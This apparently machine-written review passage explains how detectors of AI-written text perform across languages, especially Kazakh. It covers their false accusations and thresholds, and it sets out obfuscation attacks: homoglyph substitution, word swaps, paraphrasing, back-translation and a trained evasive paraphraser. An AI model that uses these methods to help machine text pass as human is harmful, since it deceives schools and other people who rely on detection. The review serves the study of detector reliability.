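# Adversarial Obfuscation and AI-Text Detection Across Languages

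## What is an AI-text detector, and what counts as evading one?

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model, rather than a person, wrote a piece of text. Universities use detectors to check student essays, and researchers hope to use them against fraud, fake reviews and political propaganda. Text written by a language model is called machine text. Obfuscation is editing machine text, by hand or with software, so that a detector no longer flags it but its meaning stays the same.

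Researchers developed the detectors and the editing methods mainly on English, but people also use detectors on other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026), a study of Kazakh, found a vendor advertising Kazakh detection with false alarms "reduced to 1%", while Turnitin, a large supplier of such checks, supports seven languages but not Kazakh. It is still unclear whether obfuscation that works on English also works on other languages, and whether detectors fail more often on languages missing from their training data. The answers depend on the kind of detector and on how one counts a failure.

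### Three kinds of detector

*Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a survey by Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), describes detection as text classification, in which a detector labels a text "AI" or "human". Detectors differ in what they base the label on.

A fine-tuned detector starts as a general language model, often one trained on raw text in many languages. Developers then train it further on texts labelled as human or machine until it can tell them apart. The model learns whatever features distinguish the two sets, including accidental ones. In Ozaman's Kazakh data, the machine texts were shorter than the human ones, and detectors trained on this data flagged short human texts too often. To work in a given language, a fine-tuned detector needs a base model that covers the language and, ideally, labelled texts in it. Machine texts are easy to generate, but human texts are harder to collect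 because, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nobody can be sure that a person wrote a given web page. Ozaman kept only passages that provably existed before then. A language absent from the labelled texts is an unseen language for that detector, even if the base model handles it well.

A statistical detector uses a language model, called the scoring model, to measure how predictable a text is. As Fraser and colleagues explain, a language model produces text one word at a time, and the usual settings restrict each choice to the more probable words. Machine text therefore tends to have low perplexity, meaning that a language model finds it easy to predict. Many papers call these detectors "zero-shot" because they need little or no training on labelled texts. They do need a scoring model that predicts the language well, plus some human texts in that language to establish what normal predictability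 looks like. In practice, statistical detectors are sometimes combined with trained classifiers. In *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection*, Macko, Moro and colleagues (2024) tested ten obfuscation methods against 37 detectors in 11 languages. For the statistical detectors, they added a small classifier on top of each statistic and trained it on labelled texts.

The third option is a ready-made detector, usually a fine-tuned model, that someone else trained on other data and the user runs as released. The user doesn't have to train anything, but has to accept the languages the detector was trained on, along with everything else about it. All five that Ozaman tested on Kazakh were trained on English data. Almost the only thing an institution can easily adjust is the score that counts as an accusation.

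(Fraser and colleagues also cover watermarking, where the maker of a language model hides a signal in its output. That depends on the maker's cooperation and is a different problem.)

### From a score to a verdict

A detector gives each text a score and labels the text machine-written if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of machine texts that the detector correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detector that catches 95% of machine text may still be useless if it also flags many human texts.

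Calibration means choosing the threshold using texts of known origin, and studies do it differently. Some keep the detector's default, typically 0.5. Some pick the point where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the widest margin, which gives a good balance but can mean falsely accusing many people. Others fix the false positive rate, commonly at 1%, and report how much machine text the detector still catches. This last figure is closest to what a school would need to know, but its reliability depends on the calibration sample. With the 391 human passages that Ozaman used, the actual false positive rate for a threshold set at 1% could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%.

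AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores above a randomly chosen human text. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score human texts above machine texts. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable verdict. One of Ozaman's fine-tuned detectors had an AUROC of 0.998 but still flagged 7.6% of human passages because its default threshold was badly placed.

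F1 combines two quantities at a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are machine text; recall is another name for the true positive rate. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are. Many studies compute F1 once for the machine class and once for the human class and average the two ("macro-averaging"). Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DETECTRL-X*, a benchmark of eight languages, do this, and it has an odd consequence. If half the texts are human, a detector that flags nothing whatsoever gets 0 on the machine class and 0.67 on the human class, hence a macro F1 of about 0.33. Scores near that value in such a benchmark can therefore come from a detector that has stopped flagging anything.

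### What the edits change

Character edits change individual characters rather than the choice of words. The editor replaces letters with homoglyphs, which look the same or similar but have different computer codes (Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а", for instance), inserts characters that have no width on the screen, or drops and mistypes letters. Homoglyphs leave the wording, grammar and meaning intact but change the sequence of codes that enters the detector, so a familiar word becomes a string that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. In the data of Macko and colleagues, homoglyph replacement altered roughly 9% of the characters, yet the similarity between the word counts before and after fell to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that level of replacement, human raters marked most of these texts as visibly damaged but readable.

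Word substitution replaces single words and leaves sentence boundaries, word order and most of the vocabulary unchanged. It targets the predictability of particular words. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), an English stress test of detectors, notes that a plain dictionary lookup ignores context, so the new word may not fit its sentence. Word-level edits can also depend on features of a particular language. One attack in *RAID* (2024), another English benchmark, deletes a share of the articles "a", "an" and "the", which can't be done in Russian or Chinese because they have no articles.

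Paraphrasing rewrites whole sentences or the whole text. Software that handles the full text at once can reorder, merge and split sentences, which removes the original rhythm and is meant to preserve only the content. Back-translation has a similar effect. A translation program turns the text into a second language and back, selecting new words and constructions each time but mostly keeping the order of ideas. Macko and colleagues found that back-translation changed around half of the characters and paraphrasing by a chat model changed about 42%, but word counts stayed fairly close to the original (similarities of 0.78 to 0.82). This is nearly the reverse of the homoglyph pattern, which is one reason to expect different detectors to react to different edits.

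Requiring that the meaning survive affects which texts count as successful evasions. An automatic language check suggested that one English-only paraphraser in the same study had switched the language of 52% of the texts it processed. A Spanish news story that comes out in English may well get past a detector, and an evaluation without a quality check would count that as a success even though the story's author has gained nothing.

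By convention, intent also matters. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian, observes that researchers model an attack as a hostile step taken after the text is written. A writer who follows a template or trims to a length limit also changes how the text scores, which can cause a wrong verdict, but this is not evasion because the writer doesn't mean to deceive anyone.

### Counting successes

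The usual measure of obfuscation is the attack success rate, which is how often an edit makes a detected machine text undetected. The rate depends heavily on which texts are counted in the denominator.

In a hypothetical example, two detectors check the same 100 machine texts before and after editing. Detector A catches 80 before editing and 20 afterwards, while Detector B catches 5 before and 1 afterwards. Every text caught after editing was also caught before, and each detector wrongly flags 1 of 100 human texts throughout.

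| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before editing | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Caught after editing | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Attack success among texts caught before | 60 / 80 = 75% | 4 / 5 = 80% |
| Share of all machine texts missed after editing | 80% | 99% |
| Fall in true positive rate | 60 points | 4 points |
| F1 on the machine class, before and after | 0.88 → 0.33 | 0.09 → 0.02 |

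Editing got 60 texts past A but only four past B. B looks easier to fool because its attack success rate is higher, but that rate counts only the five texts B caught before editing and leaves out the 95 it missed. With only five texts, the 80% rate is also fragile. Each text is worth 20 percentage points, so if B had caught two edited texts instead of one, the rate would have been 60%.

Studies don't all use the same denominator. *StealthRL* (2026), which trains a paraphraser to evade several detectors, defines attack success as 1 minus the true positive rate at 1% false positives (the fourth row of the table). This counts every missed machine text as a success, including those the detector would have missed without the attack. Macko and colleagues define attack success only in words, as changing true positives into false negatives, which could mean 60 out of 80 or 60 out of 100. Their results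 favor the former but don't settle it. Against a detector trained only on English, the attack success rate was 0.98 on Portuguese homoglyph texts, and the detector's AUROC on clean Portuguese was 0.89. If the denominator were all machine texts, the detector would have had to catch at least 98% of them before the attack, which seems high for an AUROC of 0.89.

Macko and colleagues also report the percentage by which AUROC falls from its starting value, which tends to err in the opposite direction. A detector that falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the level of guessing, has lost 47%, while one that falls from 0.60 to 0.50 has lost only 17%, so a weak detector can look robust because its score had little room to fall. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting F1 on the edited texts, which readers can compare with F1 on clean ones. Li et al. (2026), in *Learning from Dictionary*, report both F1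 and attack success rate, which seems better because an attack success rate is hard to interpret without some indication of how well the detector worked before the attack.

### Attack transfer and detector transfer

An attack transfers across languages if, for example, a homoglyph method built for English defeats a detector trained on Russian examples when applied to machine-generated Russian text. A detector transfers if, for example, it was trained on English but can still distinguish human from machine text in unaltered Russian. Either can happen without the other, so *Learning From Dictionary* lists poor accuracy in unseen languages and vulnerability to attack as separate weaknesses, and Wu and colleagues test them as separate dimensions of their benchmark.

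Testing whether an attack transfers to another language depends on whether the detector transfers too. The test needs machine texts that the detector catches before the attack. A detector that has not transferred may catch few of them, or it may catch many while also flagging many human texts. One ready-made detector in the Kazakh study flagged 52% of the machine texts from familiar generators and 81% of the human ones. We would learn very little about an attack from its success against such a detector. A fair comparison between two languages needs detectors that work on unaltered text in both, with thresholds set to similar false positive rates.

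The choice of detectors and thresholds can greatly change how easily machine text appears to evade detection. Macko and colleagues found that 27 of 37 detectors had an AUROC above 0.8 on clean English texts, but only 13 did on Arabic. Averaged over all detectors and all ten attacks, the attack success rate was similar for English (0.29) and Arabic (0.28). When they kept only the detectors with an AUROC above 0.8 in each language and set the thresholds on a tenth of the clean test data, the rate was 0.28 for English but fell to 0.14 for Arabic.

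## How much accuracy do detectors lose in languages they were not trained on?

On unedited text, published losses range from almost nothing to nearly all of a detector's advantage over guessing. The smallest losses come from a 2026 benchmark in which the best fine-tuned detectors, trained on one language, still distinguished human from machine text almost perfectly in seven others. The same detectors lost more than 20 points out of 100 when they also had to recognize human text that a chatbot had polished. Studies from 2023 found large losses even without polished text, but in one of them the kind of text changed along with the language.

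### Early results

For *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) collected human texts in seven languages and had ChatGPT and other language models write counterparts. They then fine-tuned XLM-R, a language model pretrained on raw text in about 100 languages, on labelled texts from one language at a time and tested each resulting detector on all seven languages. Each test set held equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing would score 50%.

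When ChatGPT generated the machine-written texts for both training and testing, the English-trained detector correctly classified 98.6% of English texts, 97.5% of Chinese and 96.5% of Arabic. Its accuracy fell to 80.8% on Bulgarian, 76.9% on Indonesian, 76.6% on Russian and 57.7% on Urdu.

The type of text fits this order better than distance from English does. The English training texts came from Wikipedia, how-to articles, Reddit answers, scientific abstracts and peer reviews. The Arabic test texts also came from Wikipedia, and the Chinese ones were answers to questions, much like the Reddit texts. The Urdu, Indonesian and Bulgarian texts were news, which the English training data lacked, and the Russian ones came from an existing competition dataset. Distance from English fits poorly because Chinese and Arabic are unrelated to English and have their own scripts, while Bulgarian, Russian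 and Urdu are Indo-European, like English.

Accuracy can fall this much on a new type of text in the same language. When Wang and colleagues trained an English detector only on Wikipedia, its accuracy fell from 99.7% on Wikipedia to 48% on how-to articles and 49% on Reddit. The detector in the multilingual test was trained on five kinds of English text, so it would probably lose less accuracy on a new type, but the test's design can't separate the effect of Urdu from the effect of news.

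The loss between the same two languages also depends on the generator. When the training and test text came from text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, accuracy was 95.8% on English and 79.5% on Chinese, a loss of 16 points compared with 1 point for the first model.

Accuracy also depends on the direction of transfer. The Urdu-trained detector scored 99.9% on Urdu and between 50% and 51% on every other language. It may have learned a peculiarity of the Urdu dataset instead of a general sign of machine text. Some of these figures also vary widely between training runs. Indonesian-trained detectors averaged 68% on Bulgarian, with a standard deviation of 21 points over five runs.

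Later shared tasks, in which teams compete to build detectors for the same data, have a similar weakness. In *CEAID* (2025), Macko and Kopal object that the mix of generators and domains (types of text) in one of them, *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* at the COLING 2025 conference, differed from language to language, which biases any comparison between languages. The task also included only a few unseen languages, so its results can't be used to determine which training languages transfer well to which others.

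Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023), in *MULTITuDE*, had already avoided most of this problem by using only news articles and the same eight generators in all 11 languages. They trained detectors on English, Spanish or Russian, with about 1,000 human articles per language and as many machine articles written from the same headlines. On average, the English-trained detectors had a macro F1 of 0.93 on English and 0.69 on the other ten languages. So English-trained detectors can do much worse in other languages even when the type of text stays the same. The statistical detectors labelled nearly every text as machine-written, so their results are little evidence about transfer. The same researchers later tested obfuscation on this dataset.

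### Two labels or three

DetectRL-X, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is larger and more varied. It covers English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The human texts in each language date from before 2022 and come from six domains: academic writing, news, novels, Wikipedia, general web text and pages written to rank well in search engines. Four commercial chat models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max) wrote the machine texts. All languages have the same domains and generators in equal proportions, so an uneven mix can't explain differences between languages. The dataset holds 3.46 million texts, including edited versions.

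The study compared 12 detectors, nine of them statistical. The three it calls neural are a fine-tuned XLM-R, a fine-tuned mDeBERTa (another multilingual language model), and Biscope, which feeds signals from a language model into a conventional classifier. The study measured transfer by training each detector on one language at a time and testing it on the rest. The baseline is the same detector trained on all eight languages.

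In binary classification (human or machine), the average F1 of the three neural detectors falls from 0.976 to 0.914 on languages they were not trained on. (One passage in the paper gives the starting value as 0.953, which doesn't match the paper's leaderboard.) Biscope accounts for most of the loss, dropping from 0.93 to 0.80. The fine-tuned detectors, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, start with nearly perfect scores and lose only 0.02 and 0.03.

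The results are much worse with a third label, for human text that a chatbot has polished, expanded or condensed. The neural average falls from 0.871 to 0.663, and mDeBERTa from 0.968 to 0.763. Even these lower scores are slightly inflated, because each detector's average includes the language it was trained on. Without that language, mDeBERTa averages about 0.74.

Part of the reason is that polished human text closely resembles machine text. The benchmark's human texts had an average log-likelihood, a measure of predictability, of −2.24, while its machine texts and polished human texts both averaged −1.83. A detector therefore has to use subtler cues to distinguish polished human text from machine text. The fine-tuned detectors do well when they have training texts in the language, so such cues exist, but the cues seem to carry over to other languages less well than the broad contrast between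 human and machine text.

The user's rules determine which version of the task matters. A school that bans all chatbot use can treat polished text and machine text alike, but one that allows students to polish their own writing with a chatbot needs the third label, for polished text, and should expect a detector to be much less reliable in a language it wasn't trained on.

English-trained detectors illustrate how far the benchmarks disagree:

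| Detector trained on English | Measure | On English | Best unseen language | Worst unseen language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R (Wang and colleagues) | Accuracy | 98.6% | Chinese, 97.5% | Urdu, 57.7% |
| Average of several multilingual models (Macko and colleagues) | Macro F1 | 0.929 | German, 0.810 | Arabic, 0.545 |
| mDeBERTa, two labels (Wu and colleagues) | Macro F1 | 1.000 | Portuguese, 0.996 | Chinese, 0.971 |
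| mDeBERTa, three labels (Wu and colleagues) | Macro F1 | 0.979 | Portuguese, 0.865 | Chinese, 0.686 |

The gap between the second and third rows is hard to explain with confidence because no experiment has tested the differences between the two studies one at a time. Both benchmarks use matched texts across languages and the same two labels, but DetectRL-X has more training text, six domains instead of one, and newer generators. Its row is for one strong model, while the other row is an average that includes weaker ones. The two studies also use different methods to set their thresholds.

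Even with matched data, an unseen domain can be harder for a detector than an unseen language. In the two-label task, the fine-tuned detectors of Wu and colleagues scored 0.95 and 0.96 on unseen domains, slightly below their 0.97 and 0.98 on unseen languages. An English detector that was not trained on novels may therefore do worse on an English novel than on a German news story. In the three-label task, the detectors instead scored slightly lower on unseen languages.

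### Related languages and shared scripts

In 2023, Macko and colleagues chose their languages to test whether a detector transfers best to languages similar to the one it was trained on. Each training language had two relatives among the test languages: German and Dutch for English, Portuguese and Catalan for Spanish, and Ukrainian and Czech for Russian. Arabic and Chinese were unrelated to all three. The table gives the average macro F1 for six of the eight languages that never appeared in training, and the average over all eight.

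| Training texts | German | Portuguese | Czech | Ukrainian | Arabic | Chinese | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| All three languages | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| English, three times as much | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

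Training on a related language clearly helps in some cases. Russian-trained detectors did almost as well on Ukrainian as on Russian (0.95), and Spanish-trained ones did well on Portuguese. English doesn't fit this pattern, since Spanish was a better training language than English even for German and Dutch, which are more closely related to English. Macko and colleagues suggest that English behaves differently because it dominates the pretraining text of both generators and detectors, but they didn't test this. The English result may also be specific to their setup, since in the three-label task of Wu and colleagues, English ranked fourth of eight training languages by mDeBERTa's average score on the other languages.

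Script could matter as well. Russian-trained detectors scored 15 points higher on Ukrainian than on Czech. Both are Slavic languages, but only Ukrainian shares the Cyrillic alphabet with Russian. Ukrainian is also more closely related to Russian, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the alphabet. Russian was also the best single training language for Arabic and Chinese, which might mean detectors treat all non-Latin scripts somewhat alike. But its lead over Spanish on those two languages wasn't statistically significant, and the newer benchmark gives mixed evidence. Among the six Indo-European training languages in the three-label task, Russian gave mDeBERTa its best score on Chinese (0.76) and its worst on Arabic (0.80).

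Macko and Kopal held the script constant by testing seven Central European languages that all use the Latin alphabet. Five are Slavic (Czech, Slovak, Polish, Croatian and Slovenian), and the other two are German and Hungarian. The texts were news articles and social media posts, balanced across languages, and eight language models wrote the machine texts. They used Slovak and Slovenian only for testing because those languages had too few social media posts for training. The scores are AUROC, averaged over detectors built on four base models.

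How closely the training and test languages are related explains very little of the difference in scores in these results. Slovak is so close to Czech that speakers of the two usually understand each other, yet detectors trained on Czech, German and Polish scored 0.960, 0.959 and 0.958 on Slovak, respectively. Hungarian isn't related to any of the other six languages, but detectors trained without it scored 0.961 to 0.977 on it, compared with 0.980 for detectors trained on Hungarian alone.

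The worst transfer was from Croatian to Slovenian, two closely related languages. Detectors trained on Croatian scored 0.859 on Slovenian, far below those trained on Polish (0.945), German (0.934) or even Hungarian (0.910). Adding Croatian to a set of other training languages also lowered the Slovenian score in 13 of 15 cases. Macko and Kopal call the result surprising and don't explain it. Scores varied more between base models for this pair than for any other, and because the total amount of training text was fixed, adding Croatian texts meant using fewer texts in other languages. Something about the Croatian texts might be responsible.

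Wu and colleagues report that transfer between more distant languages, from Indo-European ones to Arabic (Semitic) or Chinese (Sino-Tibetan), lowered F1 by an average of 19 points across four detectors, from 0.65–0.75 to 0.40–0.55. However, mDeBERTa scored at least 0.97 on Arabic and Chinese in the two-label task, whichever Indo-European language it was trained on, so the loss must come mainly from the three statistical detectors and from the three-label task.

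The three-label scores of mDeBERTa also show that Arabic and Chinese don't belong together:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average F1, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| An Indo-European language | Other Indo-European languages | 0.80 |
| An Indo-European language | Arabic | 0.86 |
| An Indo-European language | Chinese | 0.68 |
| Arabic | Indo-European languages | 0.60 |
| Chinese | Indo-European languages | 0.50 |

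Detectors trained on European languages did better on Arabic than on the other European languages, but a detector trained on Arabic did poorly on European ones. The distance between two languages is the same in both directions, so distance alone can't explain this asymmetry.

Differences in difficulty between languages don't explain the loss either. When the training data covered all eight languages, the four detectors averaged 0.82 in the two-label task on the languages that Wu and colleagues class as most complex (Arabic, Russian and Chinese), 0.84 on German, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and 0.81 on English. Their highest average for any single language was on Arabic.

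### More training languages

Adding training languages helps more reliably than choosing one related to the target language. In 2023 experiments, Macko and colleagues found that detectors trained on English, Spanish and Russian together averaged 0.88 on the eight unseen languages, compared with 0.83 for the best single language. Because the combined set was also three times as large, they trained another group of detectors on three times as much English, which raised the English average only from 0.69 to 0.71. Nearly all of the gain over English therefore came from the variety of languages rather than the amount of text.

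Macko and Kopal trained 31 detectors, one for every combination of their five training languages. Each was trained on 3,944 texts in total, so the five-language detector was trained on a fifth as much text in each language as a single-language detector. The five-language detector had the best average AUROC (0.967), and the one trained only on Croatian had the worst (0.933). All five single-language detectors ranked in the bottom ten.

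Most of the benefit came from adding a second language. German and Polish together reached 0.966, practically the same as all five languages. German appeared in nine of the ten best combinations and Polish in eight, but only about a third of the differences between combinations were statistically significant in the study's tests.

Each average includes the languages the detector was trained on, so the spread of 3 points is smaller than the effect on unseen languages. On Slovenian, which no detector was trained on, scores for the combinations ranged from 0.859 to 0.953. These losses are still small compared with those of 2023. The languages share a script and a region, which may reduce the losses.

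Ready-made detectors did much worse than fine-tuned ones in Macko and Kopal's tests. On the same seven languages, three ready-made detectors had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.67, and one scored 0.46 on Slovak, slightly worse than guessing. Three statistical detectors using a multilingual scoring model reached 0.69 to 0.79, while the best fine-tuned detector from each base model scored between 0.96 and 0.98. The ready-made detectors faced unfamiliar domains and generators as well as unfamiliar languages, so language alone can't explain their low scores. But someone who buys or downloads a detector usually faces all three problems.

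### Thresholds set in another language

Some of the loss in a new language comes from the detector's threshold for flagging text rather than from how well it ranks machine text above human text. In the 2023 study by Macko and colleagues, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.96 across all 11 languages but a macro F1 of only 0.85, because its default threshold wrongly flagged 26% of human texts. This is one reason benchmarks that report AUROC find smaller losses than those that report F1 or accuracy.

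The effect is easiest to isolate in a statistical detector, because its training texts only set the threshold. Wu and colleagues tested one such detector, GECScore, which scores a text by how much a grammar-correction program changes it. Its F1 on Chinese texts was 0.80 with a threshold chosen on Chinese and 0.56 with one chosen on English. On Spanish texts, its F1 was 0.91 with a Spanish threshold and 0.36 with the Chinese one, close to the 0.33 that a detector gets by giving every text the same label. All of these losses come from the threshold, so a user with enough Spanish texts of known origin could undo the loss on Spanish by choosing a new one.

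The average F1 of the nine statistical detectors fell only from 0.68 to 0.64 on unseen languages, mainly because most of them were already weak on the languages they were trained on.

Fine-tuned detectors have the same problem when they must keep false positives low. Wu and colleagues also set each threshold to give 1% false positives in the training language, then applied it to the other languages. With these thresholds, XLM-R's score fell from 0.995 to 0.884 and mDeBERTa's from 0.995 to 0.957, larger losses than with the balanced threshold. The detectors did far worse on some language pairs. On Spanish, the Russian-trained mDeBERTa had an F1 of 0.93 with the balanced threshold but only 0.59 with the threshold set for 1% false positives.

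In that case, the detector was so accurate in Russian that allowing 1% false positives meant lowering the threshold, which reduced its F1 on Russian from 0.999 to 0.995. Lowering a threshold can't make a detector miss more machine texts, so the additional errors on Spanish must be human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, an F1 of 0.59 means that the detector flagged roughly two in three human texts, when the threshold was meant to flag one in a hundred.

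## In an unsupported language, do detectors accuse human writers or miss machine text?

Detectors can make either error, depending on the detector and its threshold. The most direct evidence comes from Kazakh. In 2026, Ozaman measured both errors on the same Kazakh texts. One ready-made detector flagged 81.4% of human passages, while another flagged nothing at all. The best statistical detector flagged very little human text but missed half of the machine text.

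### How the Kazakh study worked

AINA-KK, the study's benchmark, contains 3,811 human passages from before ChatGPT's release. They come from Kazakh Wikipedia, 27 news outlets, general web pages, and student reports and essays posted on 68 educational websites. Nearly all are 120 to 320 words long.

Nine generators produced another 5,597 passages. Eight are language models, including KazLLM and Sherkala, which were adapted for Kazakh, and the ninth is a translation system. Some of these passages are machine text, which a model wrote either on a given topic or as a continuation of a human passage's opening. Others are mixed, such as human text that a model polished or a human opening joined to a machine continuation. The error rates below exclude mixed passages unless stated otherwise.

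Ozaman fine-tuned two multilingual models, XLM-R and mDeBERTa, on text from four of the language models and kept text from the other four for testing. Each topic's passages went entirely into either the training or the test data.

To calibrate a detector, Ozaman chose the threshold that flagged 1% of a set of human passages the detector hadn't trained on, then applied it unchanged to 1,530 human test passages. A school would also have to set up its detector before seeing any new submissions. The five ready-made detectors first ran at their default threshold of 0.5.

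### Ready-made detectors fail in both directions

The machine texts in this table come from the four generators that supplied the training data for the fine-tuned detectors. None of the ready-made detectors was trained on the study's data.

| Ready-made detector | AUROC | Human passages flagged | Student reports and essays flagged | Machine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 0.292 | 81.4% | 70.4% | 52.2% |
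| Desklib | 0.537 | 59.3% | 79.6% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 0.621 | 25.5% | 33.3% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI (built for GPT-2) | 0.650 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0.499 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

HC3 has a false positive rate of 0%, lower than the 1% that one vendor advertises for Kazakh, but it's useless because it never detects machine text. A low false positive rate means little unless the vendor also publishes the true positive rate at the same threshold.

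The detectors' ranking changes with text length. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, Fakespot's false positive rate rose from 25.5% to 87.6%, while TMR's fell from 81.4% to 14.2%. A school that chose between the two by testing them on full essays would choose the worse one for short answers.

Recalibrating the thresholds on Kazakh didn't help. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, none of the five detectors caught more than 1.3% of machine passages, and four flagged 1.6% to 2.5% of the human test passages. Picking passages at random would have worked about as well. The detectors gave their highest scores to some human passages as well as machine ones, and a new threshold can't fix that.

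Detectors can have low false positive rates in a language they support. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on English essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. Ozaman didn't test any commercial detectors, so the Kazakh results apply only to detectors that anyone can download.

### Detectors calibrated or trained on Kazakh

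Once calibrated, the statistical detectors rarely flagged human writers, but they missed most of the machine text. In the main comparison, their false positive rates on the test passages were between 0.6% and 1.4%. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two related language models, performed best, catching 50.3% of machine passages from the four training generators. The other seven combinations of detector and scoring model caught between 1.3% and 16.5%.

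Binoculars has missed machine text in other languages too. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Binoculars that used different scoring models before using it to estimate how much of the web is machine text. It caught 15% of the non-English machine text in a multilingual benchmark, so they used it only on English pages.

The fine-tuned detectors instead mistook human writing for machine text. At its default threshold, mDeBERTa caught essentially all machine text from the generators it was trained on, but it flagged 7.6% of human passages and 24.4% of 50-word human excerpts. XLM-R flagged 21.1% of the excerpts.

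Part of the reason is that 18.5% of machine texts in the training data had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of human passages. Sherkala wrote the shortest texts of any generator, and adding its output and KazLLM's to the training data raised mDeBERTa's false positive rate on the 50-word excerpts much further, to 82.2%.

Calibration reduced mDeBERTa's false positive rate to 0.8% on full passages and 1.0% on 50-word excerpts, but the detector then missed about a third of 50-word machine excerpts. Even on full passages, it caught only 47.1% of the text from KazLLM and 62.7% from Sherkala, the two Kazakh models, compared with at least 96.8% from every other language model. The two models' adaptation to Kazakh may explain the gap, but so may their small size, their shared Llama base, or the different settings Ozaman used to run them.

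Errors are harder to define when a passage mixes human and machine writing. The calibrated mDeBERTa flagged 82.5% of passages in which a model continued a human opening of about 50 words, but only 7.7% of human passages that a model had polished.

A study of Arabic found that polishing had a far larger effect on a different detector. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, tested a commercial detector, Originality.AI, on 400 human articles published in 2020 or earlier. It flagged 8% of the originals and 88% of the versions that certain language models had lightly polished. The two studies used different detectors and polishing, so the difference in their results is weak evidence about Kazakh and Arabic themselves. But a low false positive rate on untouched human text doesn't protect a writer who asks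 a chatbot to tidy up a few sentences.

### What a flag is worth

A detector can flag machine text more often than human text and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, if most submissions are honest. Suppose a university uses Fakespot to check 1,000 Kazakh submissions, 50 of which are machine-written. Fakespot's true positive rate is about 36% across all the machine test passages, including those from the four held-out generators.

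- Human texts flagged: 950 × 0.255 ≈ 242
- Machine texts flagged: 50 × 0.36 = 18
- Share of flags that fall on honest writers: 242 / (242 + 18) ≈ 93%

Only about 7% of the flags are correct. The university would get 5% by picking submissions at random.

A flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by the detector's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. For Fakespot, this ratio is 0.36 / 0.255, or about 1.4. The odds before checking are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, so the ratio would have to exceed 19 for a flag to be more likely right than wrong.

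The result is less extreme when machine text is more common. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. If 24% of the submissions were machine-written, about 69% of the texts Fakespot flagged would still be human-written.

Here is the same calculation for other detectors in the Kazakh study, again with 50 machine texts among 1,000 submissions:

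| Detector and threshold | Honest writers flagged | Machine texts caught | Machine texts missed | Share of flags on honest writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMR, default | 773 | 28 | 22 | 97% |
| Fakespot, default | 242 | 18 | 32 | 93% |
| HC3, default | 0 | 0 | 50 | no flags |
| mDeBERTa, default | 72 | 49 | 1 | 59% |
| Best Binoculars, calibrated | 8 | 29 | 21 | 21% |
| mDeBERTa, calibrated | 8 | 47 | 3 | 14% |

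With its default threshold, mDeBERTa finds nearly all of the machine texts, but most of its flags are wrong. Calibration removes most of these false flags, though the figures in the last row are uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the calibrated false positive rate runs from 0.1% to 3.7%. At 3.7%, the detector would flag 35 honest writers instead of 8, and 43% of its flags would be wrong.

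### Why a good AUROC can hide both failures

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. False positive rates below 1% cover a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. In principle, a detector could catch no machine text at those thresholds and still have an AUROC of 0.99. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.931 but caught only half of the machine text when calibrated to 1% false positives.

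A detector can also have a high AUROC and still falsely accuse human writers, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A detector that gives every human text a score of 0.6 and every machine text a score of 0.9 has an AUROC of 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags every text as machine-written. The fine-tuned Kazakh detectors had a milder version of this problem at their default thresholds.

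An average over generators can also hide a weakness. mDeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.984 on the four held-out language models together, but it missed more than half of KazLLM's passages at the calibrated threshold.

A high AUROC may reflect differences in genre and form rather than authorship. Ozaman trained a simple classifier on 23 surface features, such as punctuation and variation in sentence length, and it reached 0.979. The human passages were excerpts from published pages, while the machine passages were complete compositions, so they differed in genre and form as well as authorship. For example, 86% of human test passages contained a digit, compared with 28% of machine passages from the training generators. Ozaman therefore treats the ranking results as an upper bound on detector performance with real submissions.

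*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* found an extreme case in Russian, where the human and machine texts came from different sources. A classifier given only each text's source had a median AUROC of 1.0, so a detector tested on such data could score perfectly by recognizing the source.

### Limits of the Kazakh evidence

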